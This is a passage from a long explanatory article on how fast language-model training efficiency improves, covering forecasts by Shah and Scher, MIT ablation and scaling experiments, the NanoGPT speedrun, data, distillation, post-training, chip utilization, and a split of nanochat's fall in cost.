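Shah and Scher agreed on more than their argument suggested. Shah thought 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up, and Scher said he wouldn't defend any particular number from his lines. To make their remaining disagreement concrete, both predicted the least training compute any model would have used to reach 65 on the index by September 29, 2026. A year before that date, the most efficient model at that level was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 and used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

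| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall implied by the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13× |

Shah's central forecast is close to the training budgets of GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. He expected it to overstate the kind of catch-up progress he cared about, because tuning to the index's tests and longer reasoning would also raise scores.

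The deadline has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, so current scores can't be used to settle the forecast. When the company announced version 4.3 in September 2026, the best models scored 53, well below DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the old version a year earlier. Settling the forecast would require running the ten tests from the 2025 version on newer small models and finding reliable figures for their training compute.

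The answer would still be informative. If efficiency gains were 3-fold a year, the least compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's. If they were 16-fold a year, it would be 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is between Shah's and Scher's central forecasts.

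## Measuring efficiency gains by experiment

Comparing released models gives a rate of progress but doesn't identify the changes behind it. At Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds that hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Researchers can also train models specifically to measure what each change contributes. These experiments have mostly found slower progress, partly because they use little compute and some methods help more as compute grows.

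### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers take a modern model, put back the older version of one component, retrain it, and compare how much compute the two versions of the model need to reach the same loss. If the model needs 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with the old component and 10¹⁵ with the new one, the new component provides a 1.5-fold efficiency gain.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran experiments on several of the main changes made to language models between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

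| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer, instead of after it | 1.87× |
| A newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training), AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| A newer way to encode each token's position in the text (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer mathematical function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
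| A newer schedule for shrinking the training steps | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the single gains, including the gain from adopting the transformer, gives a prediction that the modern model is 21.7 times as efficient as the older design. When the researchers trained both complete models, the modern one was 7.9 times as efficient. For four changes made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare measuring gains singly to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit that engine, in which case the test would exaggerate how much the newer engine improved cars. A forecaster who multiplies the gains claimed in separate papers will probably overestimate progress for the same reason.

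The result also depends on how well researchers tune the old method. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, many of them newer. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers make training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. But changing only AdamW's learning rate, the size of its training steps, made training up to twice as fast in a recipe that several of those papers used for a model with 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, so these runs can't show whether the advantage levels off or disappears. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large model, did adopt a variant of one of the new optimizers.

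### Two lines with different slopes

A scaling experiment repeats the comparison at several sizes. Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models with about 2 to 29 million parameters. The oldest was the LSTM, a common design for language models before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The second approximated a transformer from 2017, and the third was a modern transformer. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a line for each family:

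loss − 1.9 = A / Cᵅ

Here C is training compute. A larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same slope, so the changes between them give about the same gain at any size. The LSTM's slope is clearly flatter. To see what that does to the gain, suppose a lab trains a transformer with compute C, and let C′ be the compute an LSTM would need to match it. Write p for the LSTM's exponent and q for the transformer's. Equal loss means

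A(LSTM) / C′ᵖ = A(transformer) / C^q

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

gain = C′ / C = (A(LSTM) / A(transformer))^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, but if the new method has the steeper slope, the gain grows with compute. For the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer, the exponent is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so the transformer's gain grows roughly as the cube root of compute. With the fitted constants, it rises from about 60 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 600 at 10²¹.

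The same formula explains why a method can look useless in a small test. When the lines for the old and new methods have different slopes, they cross at some point, and below that point the new method needs more compute.

The second scale-dependent improvement the researchers found was in how developers split compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into a larger model, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow as fast as model size. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the older one wastes more and more compute above that. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a 3.7-fold gain from switching to the newer rule at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical large training run in 2023. They didn't train models to measure this gain, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers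 followed.

### Reconstructing the gain up to 2023

At that 2023 budget, replacing LSTMs with transformers gives an estimated 352-fold gain. Better splitting of compute contributes the factor of 3.7. The smaller changes contribute a factor of 2.6, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, for which the researchers took a twofold gain from other studies. Together these come to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, the researchers calculate each one's share from logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the better split for 16%, or 88% together.

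The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated in 2024. Better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, which the reconstruction leaves out, could account for some of the difference.

The estimated gain has also changed between versions of the paper. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a 6,930-fold gain for the same period, about twice the latest figure. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the researchers' lab, attributes 91% of the gain to the two main changes, but for a 2025 compute budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain has varied less than the estimate of its size.

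The size of the gain is uncertain because it comes from extending the lines far beyond the experiments. Ho points out that the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, to estimate gains at up to 10²³. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs, because a 1,300-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the transformer, roughly a hundred million times more than the largest LSTM run in the experiments. To test how much the slopes matter, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between them by 25% in either direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

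They also acknowledge that better settings might have made the LSTMs scale better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

### Measured progress without a new method

With a steeper slope, efficiency can appear to improve steadily long after the last invention. Suppose nobody improves on the 2017-style transformer, and a lab that starts with 10¹⁸ FLOP quadruples its training compute every year. The transformer's gain over the LSTM starts at a factor of 60 and grows as the cube root of compute.

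| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the first transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10¹⁸ | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ | 240 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 960 | 1 |
| 9 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 3,840 | 1 |

Efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year if an analyst compares each year's model with an LSTM, but not at all if the comparison is with the first transformer. Both results are correct because an efficiency gain is always relative to some older method.

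*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers trained on ever more compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers doesn't grow if they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

A forecaster should therefore use the same reference method for the efficiency gain as for the training requirement. Cotra's anchors, for example, assume the methods of 2020, when large language models were already transformers, so the 352-fold gain over LSTMs doesn't lower those requirements. Of the gains in the reconstruction, only those from the better split and the smaller changes could lower them, and together these come to about 10-fold by 2023.

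This doesn't explain every fast estimate from released models. Scher's catch-up lines track the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. Once someone has trained a transformer to that score with the least compute a transformer needs, more scaling can't lower the line. The falls he measured since 2023 must come from something else, such as better data, distillation, newer methods or errors in the compute estimates. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote with little growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

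Released models provide little evidence on whether efficiency gains vary with scale. In their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues assumed that the gains are the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test for a difference.

### Which advances need large budgets?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into two kinds. A compute-independent advance helps about as much in small training runs as in large ones. A compute-dependent advance helps little or even hurts in small training runs, but helps a great deal in large ones.

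From published results, the researchers estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts models, and they call both compute-dependent. They estimate gains of only about 1.7-fold each for two compute-independent changes, rotary encoding and layer normalization, an earlier method of rescaling values. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers on the study, guesses in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

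The range for the transformer comes from two comparisons in the paper that introduced it. A smaller transformer matched a translation system that used 23 times as much compute, and a transformer trained with seven times as much compute as the first matched a system that used about 52 times as much as it did. The cube-root rule would predict that the efficiency gain rises from 23 to about 44. That is fairly close to the result, but it is only a rough check because the transformers were compared with two different kinds of system.

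Sanderson and colleagues also ran experiments on two small GPT-2-style models. Two of the changes they tested reduce the work of attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, while multi-query attention mainly saves memory when the finished model runs.

| Change | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
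|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results only partly support the classification. The two compute-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model, as expected, but by these figures neither became better than the baseline. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so those changes may also depend on scale, helping less as models grow. The figures for sparse attention also conflict. In the larger model, it reached a lower loss than the baseline in the same number of training steps, which should give a gain above 1 by the researchers' definition. The two model sizes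 are too close together to show what happens at the frontier.

The evidence is better for mixture-of-experts models. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and found that the efficiency gain over ordinary transformers grows with compute. For one design, they predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10²² FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

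If they are right, the constant twofold gain that Gundlach and colleagues assumed is too low for large runs, and progress relative to ordinary transformers didn't stop. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study with an even higher estimate, 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain grows with scale in all of these studies, but at different rates.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

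Sanderson and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, to argue that models could keep improving even if developers' compute stopped growing. DeepSeek reported training it with 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, about 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100 to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse.

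The two companies used different chips and different training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mixture of experts from that of DeepSeek's other improvements. DeepSeek also did some of its arithmetic with fewer bits per number, which lets a chip do more operations per hour, so the difference in FLOP could be smaller than the difference in hours. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures altogether. Meta's model may also be easy to beat, an objection Shah raised about catch-up estimates.

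Even if the figures are correct, they show what a company with a large budget could do. DeepSeek's chip-hours equal about 2,000 chips running for two months. Josephson adds that the most helpful improvements for DeepSeek were compute-dependent. The example therefore gives some reason to expect continued progress at a large fixed budget, but much less to expect a similar gain for someone with eight chips.

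### A race to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives direct evidence about efficiency gains at small compute budgets. Contestants compete to train a model to a set loss in the least time on eight H100s. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with up to 124 million active parameters. The competition publishes the method and training curve of every record-setting entry.

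In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record from these logs. Nearly all the time saved came from using fewer FLOP. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier, contributed only about a 1.1-fold speedup between 2024 and 2026, but the starting program was already highly optimized, so there was little left to gain that way.

Earlier improvements of that kind may have been larger. Training the biggest GPT-2 cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 in the cost reduction to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer FLOP, which leaves a factor of a little over 2 for everything else. He warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four.

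Gundlach estimates that efficiency rises 1.6-fold a year, with model size and data held constant. This rate depends on the number of years over which he spreads the total gain. Contestants achieved that gain, roughly 30-fold, in about two years, which would be more than 5-fold a year. But they started from a GPT-2-style recipe, so he spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out.

The result is almost the same as the 1.58-fold a year he derives from his team's experiments for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. He calls the match suspiciously close. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the speedrun rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while the experiments imply only 2.85-fold. Some speedrun tricks probably work only on models of the size used in the speedrun, and the gains were already slightly smaller in a second competition with larger models.

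The 1.58 figure comes from spreading a total gain of 155-fold over 2012 to 2023. Forethought takes the same gain from an earlier version of the paper but spreads it over 2017 to 2025, which gives a halving time of about 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

The speedrun also leaves out gains from better training data. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that includes them. The researchers took one publicly available training recipe and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better recipes improved efficiency 3.7-fold over the period, and better data improved it 12-fold.

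Multiplying these separate gains gives 44-fold, but the newest recipe and data together improved efficiency only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. In the MIT ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate ones. The researchers expect some newer recipes to help more in larger runs, while careful data filtering may matter less there, because large models can learn from lower-quality text without losing much performance.

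### Choosing a rate for a given budget

| Compute per training run | Period | Evidence | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012–2023 | MIT experiments, about 20-fold in total | 1.3× |
| About 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2012–2023 | MIT experiments, 155-fold in total | 1.6× |
| 124 million parameters | 2019–2026 | NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | Recipes and data together | 1.6× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012–2023 | MIT experiments, extrapolated to 3,360-fold | 2.1× |

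Only the fourth row includes better data, and none includes post-training, so the full rates are probably higher. Forecasters of frontier models should start from the last row, or from studies of large released models. They shouldn't treat efficiency gains and growth in compute as independent, because some of the gain appears only when training runs get bigger. In the example with no new method, if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the measured gain over an LSTM would fall from 1.6-fold to 1.26-fold a year. The same dependence affects forecasts of how much AI systems could speed up research without more chips.

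For a small budget, the forecaster should use the gain at that budget. Suppose a new method is 1,000 times as efficient as today's in a run of 10²² FLOP, and its gain grows as the cube root of compute. In a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only about 46-fold. A hobbyist who applied the 1,000-fold figure to this smaller run would expect the model to match one trained with today's methods on 10²¹ FLOP. It would actually match one trained on 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a twentieth as much.

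## Deciding what counts as an efficiency gain

A measured rate of efficiency gain usually combines several kinds of improvement, some of which can't continue for long. Suppose a lab cuts the cost of training a certain model to a quarter in one year. A better optimizer halves the cost, and raising chip utilization (the share of their peak speed that chips achieve) from 40% to 80% halves it again. The next year, utilization can rise only from 80% to 100%, a factor of 1.25, so even if another new optimizer halves the cost again, the total cut would be at most 2.5-fold, rather than the 4-fold cut predicted by extrapolating the first year's total.

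A researcher with enough information could separate the sources in five steps:

1. Divide the fall in cost by the fall in the price of peak FLOP. This removes the effect of cheaper hardware.
2. Divide what remains by the fall in the number of FLOP used. The result is the gain from engineering that raises utilization.
3. Train the old and new methods on both the old and the new data, at several compute budgets. This splits the fall in FLOP between method and data.
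4. Find out whether another model produced any of the data, and if so add a share of that model's training compute.
5. Compare the model before and after post-training, with the same number of tokens per answer.

Developers rarely publish enough for anyone to follow all five steps, so most published splits contain guesses.

### Learning methods

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, that better learning methods have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts changes to a model's architecture and optimizer, but leaves out the transformer itself and the corrected split between parameters and data. His estimate multiplies rough factors of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, 1.5 for the smaller changes in the MIT ablations, and 2 for newer changes the ablations didn't cover.

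Byrnes says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model. One commenter listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that the MIT team hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gives about a twofold efficiency gain. That estimate looks high, since Wen and colleagues found no new optimizer more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned older one. A member of the MIT team replied that their paper only covers the period up to mid-2023 and that they consider several later techniques important.

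The figure of 3 for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low for large runs, where Tian and colleagues measured a gain of about 7. Using 7 raises Byrnes's total from 9 to 21. The NanoGPT speedrun also suggests a higher total, at least for small models. METR (2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut training time 31-fold on fixed data, an average of only 4.6% per record.

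Even a 21-fold gain over eight years averages less than 1.5-fold a year. Gains of this kind have no known limit and can compound as long as researchers keep finding better methods.

Some important changes hardly affect this number. For example, newer forms of attention let models handle long texts without running out of memory, and Byrnes doesn't know how to put a value on them. Dwarkesh's article on pre-training data suggests that the main benefit of new model designs was to make larger training runs possible. Training a large model with an older design might fail halfway through or exceed the chips' memory. Comparing two small models that both train successfully doesn't measure this benefit.

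### Better training data

A model learns more from each token if the text resembles the work it will do. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but does far better on tests. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Alibaba also used more data overall, so some of the difference comes from ordinary scaling.

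Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell data to AI developers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. He admits he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes settling the question by training models with an old and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, with fixed compute.

The experiment in Dwarkesh's article, which found a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes, is close to what he proposed. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. But the result depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 collection, probably because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

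Gundlach partly disagrees with Millidge. OpenAI probably trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, and Karpathy later matched its score on HellaSwag with under 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed less than 10 billion. But OpenAI trained many times on a small dataset, while Karpathy used each text once and chose a better balance between model size and data. Gundlach estimates that better text alone, with dataset size held fixed, gave only a 2- to 4-fold gain. Better text and better use of it together gave around 10-fold or more at some scales. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

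The measure of performance matters for the same reason. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold a year is based on loss on fixed collections of text. Byrnes points out that better training data improves this loss only slightly, so it is a poor explanation for their estimate, but it could explain much of the faster rates that researchers get from benchmarks. He also suggests that data helped Gopher do so well against two model families released in 2023. Gopher's training collection included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as theirs.

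Filtering can't improve data forever. Most of the collections in the Dwarkesh experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web, and the stricter the filter, the sooner a developer has to repeat text. Developers can instead pay experts to write new material, but then progress depends on how much they spend. Millidge expects AGI somewhat later because covering every human skill with expert examples would be slow and very expensive. But if AI systems learn to run data experiments themselves, they could speed this work up considerably.

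### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model, called the student, learns from a larger one, called the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but a teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every other word, so the student learns more from each example.

An early case was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% of BERT's compute to train. That looks like a 33-fold efficiency gain.

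The gain disappears if one counts the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose training BERT, the teacher, took 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT took 3. Someone starting from nothing would need 103 units to get DistilBERT, slightly more than for BERT. If ten students share the teacher, each accounts for 13 units, 10 for its share of the teacher's training and 3 for its own, and the gain is about 7.7-fold. A small company that can download the teacher for free gets the whole 33-fold gain. Most datasets of released models record only the student's compute, so estimates of catch-up progress include this gain.

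A student model that only imitates its teacher can't be expected to surpass it, so somebody must first train a better teacher. Distillation can still contribute to a frontier model if the developer has an even larger model to use as the teacher, but the developer then has to spend compute on training both. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

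A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that distillation brings a one-time improvement when developers adopt it. Byrnes replied that students of a fixed size keep improving because their teachers do. Both can be right if students stay the same distance behind their teachers, since they then improve at the same rate and for the same reasons. An analyst who lists the teachers' progress and the students' progress as separate gains counts the same improvement twice.

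Synthetic data doesn't always come from a stronger model. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned from games it played against itself, and the rules determined who had won. The same commenter would count such data as an algorithmic gain, because a better algorithm produced it. That classification is largely a matter of convention, but this kind of data can make a model better than anything it could have imitated.

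### Post-training

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed around 10 times as much pre-training compute to match o1, the company's first reasoning model, on one test of graduate-level science and two of mathematics. Ho and Berg based the estimate on how other models' test scores rise with pre-training compute.

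Epoch AI lists gains of usually 5- to 30-fold for the individual techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined. Multiplying these gains, so that three 10-fold gains become 1,000-fold, is misleading because each comes from a different test and techniques that fix the same weakness overlap. Reasoning models also generate far more tokens per answer, so some of the gain on their tests comes from inference compute.

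Byrnes doesn't count most post-training as an efficiency gain. A commenter objected that a small model with post-training can match a larger one without it, and that this is what "efficiency gain" means. The objection works for tasks that a model without post-training can do if it is large enough. On tasks that need long, careful reasoning, a model without post-training might not succeed with any realistic amount of compute, in which case the gain has no meaningful size.

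Each post-training technique raises performance once, so the gains compound only if researchers keep inventing new ones. Developers have also put much more compute into reinforcement learning since the first reasoning models. The resulting improvement comes from extra compute, so a forecaster who already includes that compute in total training compute shouldn't also count the improvement as an efficiency gain.

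### Engineering and chip utilization

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Engineers reduce the waiting by rearranging calculations and overlapping communication with arithmetic. This lowers the cost of a training run without changing the number of FLOP it takes.

A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published figures for utilization during training. Nvidia's Megatron-LM achieved 30% on a single chip in 2019, Google's PaLM 46% in 2022, and Meta's Llama 4 about 39% in 2025. The highest figure on the list is 55%, from 2024. A lab at 40% could gain at most 2.5-fold by raising utilization to 100%.

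Engineers have to work hard to keep utilization steady, because faster chips and larger clusters create new delays. Byrnes thinks that on fixed hardware, engineers might eventually make a hasty first program 20 times as fast. Even after months of improvement, another factor of 3 might remain. Small gains also keep turning up. For example, installing a newer version of the PyTorch software library made one program in the NanoGPT speedrun contest 9% faster. But Byrnes doesn't believe such work could provide another factor of 10 every two years.

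The speedup from storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits is also limited, since a number needs at least one bit. If speed rose in proportion to the reduction in bits, going from 16 bits to 1 would make computation 16 times faster, but models would probably stop learning properly well before reaching 1 bit.

### Amodei's estimate of 4-fold a year

Dario Amodei measures progress in "compute multipliers." A multiplier of 2 lets a company reach a given score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote in 2025 that companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. He guessed that the combined gain at the time was about 4-fold a year.

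Byrnes finds this hard to believe. Over the seven years or more that Amodei has worked on transformers, 4-fold a year would compound to 16,000-fold, and Byrnes thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000-fold even if progress used to be slower. He suspects Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, suppose a lab doubles its number of chips, and communication delays in the larger cluster cut utilization from 60% to 40%. Once its engineers get utilization back to 60%, the lab can do twice as much computation as before. But if it credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies that by the doubling in chips, it counts a 3-fold gain.

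Amodei's 4-fold figure may also include cheaper hardware. He gives his example in dollars and says new generations of hardware have the same effect as better algorithms. He also notes that his team's earlier estimate, 1.68-fold a year, left out efficiency and hardware, which suggests that his own figure may include them. Byrnes, citing Epoch AI, puts the improvement in peak FLOP per dollar at 30% a year. If Amodei's figure includes that improvement, about 3.1-fold a year remains for everything else. Anyone who multiplies the 4-fold figure by the fall in chip prices may therefore be counting that fall twice.

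Commenters replied that Amodei's guess was only for the rate in 2025. If the yearly gain rose steadily from 1.68-fold to 4-fold over seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold, well below Byrnes's minimum. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up much, since the easiest improvements should have come early. One commenter suggested that a growing number of researchers could make up for that.

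Others had assumed that compute multipliers include better data, but Byrnes thinks the wording doesn't support this. In a rough calculation, Byrnes's limit of 10-fold for learning methods and a factor of 2.5 for engineering multiply to 25-fold, or 1.6-fold a year over seven years. Including the 12-fold gain from data in the Dwarkesh experiment raises the total to 300-fold, or 2.3-fold a year. Another 10-fold for reasoning models raises it to 3,000-fold, or 3.1-fold a year, though Amodei discusses reasoning separately, so that last factor probably doesn't belong in his figure. The gains come from different tests and amounts of compute, so these totals are only illustrative.

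Anson Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI came out later the same month and doesn't mention Byrnes. Ho agrees that better data and a few scale-dependent methods explain much of the measured progress, but keeps 10-fold a year as his best guess. He hesitates to attribute most of the progress to data, partly because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress. He isn't convinced that either explanation fits the numbers. Part of his disagreement with Byrnes is about definitions, since Ho's rate includes data and post-training, which Byrnes's 10-fold total excludes.

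### Splitting a 600-fold fall in cost

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a small public program for training language models, and anyone can try to split its total cost reduction since GPT-2 into separate sources. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's comparison. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors, at $8 an hour each, for about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat reached a slightly higher average score on 22 tests in about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

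Byrnes suggests that hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8. He says he didn't check these figures in detail, and other splits fit the total equally well. The table's last column projects the next seven years, assuming hardware and learning methods improve by the same factors again while engineering and data stop improving.

| Split | Hardware | Methods | Engineering | Data | Total | Next seven years |
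|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | 600 | 30 |
| Mostly data | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 20 | 600 | 12 |
| Mostly methods | 6 | 20 | 2.5 | 2 | 600 | 120 |
| From Gundlach's estimates | 10 | 9 | 2.25 | 3 | about 600 | 90 |

The last row starts from Gundlach's split for Karpathy's $672 replication in 2024, and attributes the threefold fall in FLOP to data and the remaining ninefold fall in cost to methods. The four rows are consistent about the past, but their projections differ tenfold.

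Prices and FLOP counts narrow down two of the factors. Gundlach lists the TPU v3 at 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s for around $3 an hour, so hardware improved about 6-fold per dollar. Gundlach's figure is 11-fold, partly because he credits the H100 with twice that speed. The higher speed is probably the one Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros, a shortcut ordinary training doesn't use.

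GPT-2's dataset held about 10.7 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, one pass through it with 1.5 billion parameters took nearly 10²⁰ FLOP. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the number of passes for certain, but Gundlach assumes 10 and Epoch AI assumes 20 in its database. Those assumptions give a total of about 1 to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 24 to 48 times the 4 × 10¹⁹ that *nanochat* needs. Dividing 600 by the hardware gain and then by the fall in FLOP leaves a factor of 2 to 4 for engineering. Eight H100s could do about 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three hours, so nanochat runs at about 46% utilization, and engineering can at most roughly double its speed on the same chips.

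None of this shows how much of the gain came from methods and how much from data. The two factors multiply to 24 to 48, which is consistent with both the "mostly data" row and the "mostly methods" row. To separate them, someone would have to train nanochat on GPT-2's kind of text and GPT-2 on nanochat's, as in the third step of the procedure. The project's public record contains one partial test. In March 2026, switching to a different dataset cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, a 1.4-fold gain.

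The fall in cost also depends on which price one uses. The two-hour version costs about $48 at normal rates, or around $15 on spare capacity that the provider can take back at any time. The original run cost $43,000 in 2019, so the cost has fallen about 900-fold at the first price and nearly 2,900-fold at the second, although both prices buy the same computation. Only the fall in FLOP reduces the training requirement in a compute forecast. For nanochat, that fall is 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for cost.

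## Measuring the falling cost of running a given capability

The leading developers don't publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't count the FLOP used to produce an answer. They do publish their prices per million tokens, and researchers use these to estimate how quickly a given ability becomes cheaper to run. Estimates of the yearly fall in price range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold. After allowing for competition and cheaper chips, one group attributes a fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. Over the same period, the price of the best available performance rose.

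### From prices to efficiency

The price of a task is the product of four factors:

price per task = tokens × chip work per token × cost of chip work × markup

Chip work is how much of a chip's capacity a token takes up, and the markup is the price divided by the provider's cost. A provider with a markup of 2 charges twice what it spends. Because the factors multiply, a researcher can divide out those that have nothing to do with algorithms:

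1. Choose a level of performance, such as 50% on a science test.
2. For each date, find the cheapest model on sale that reaches it.
3. Fit a line through the logarithms of those prices to get the yearly fall.
4. Divide by the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar.
5. Divide by the yearly fall in the markup.
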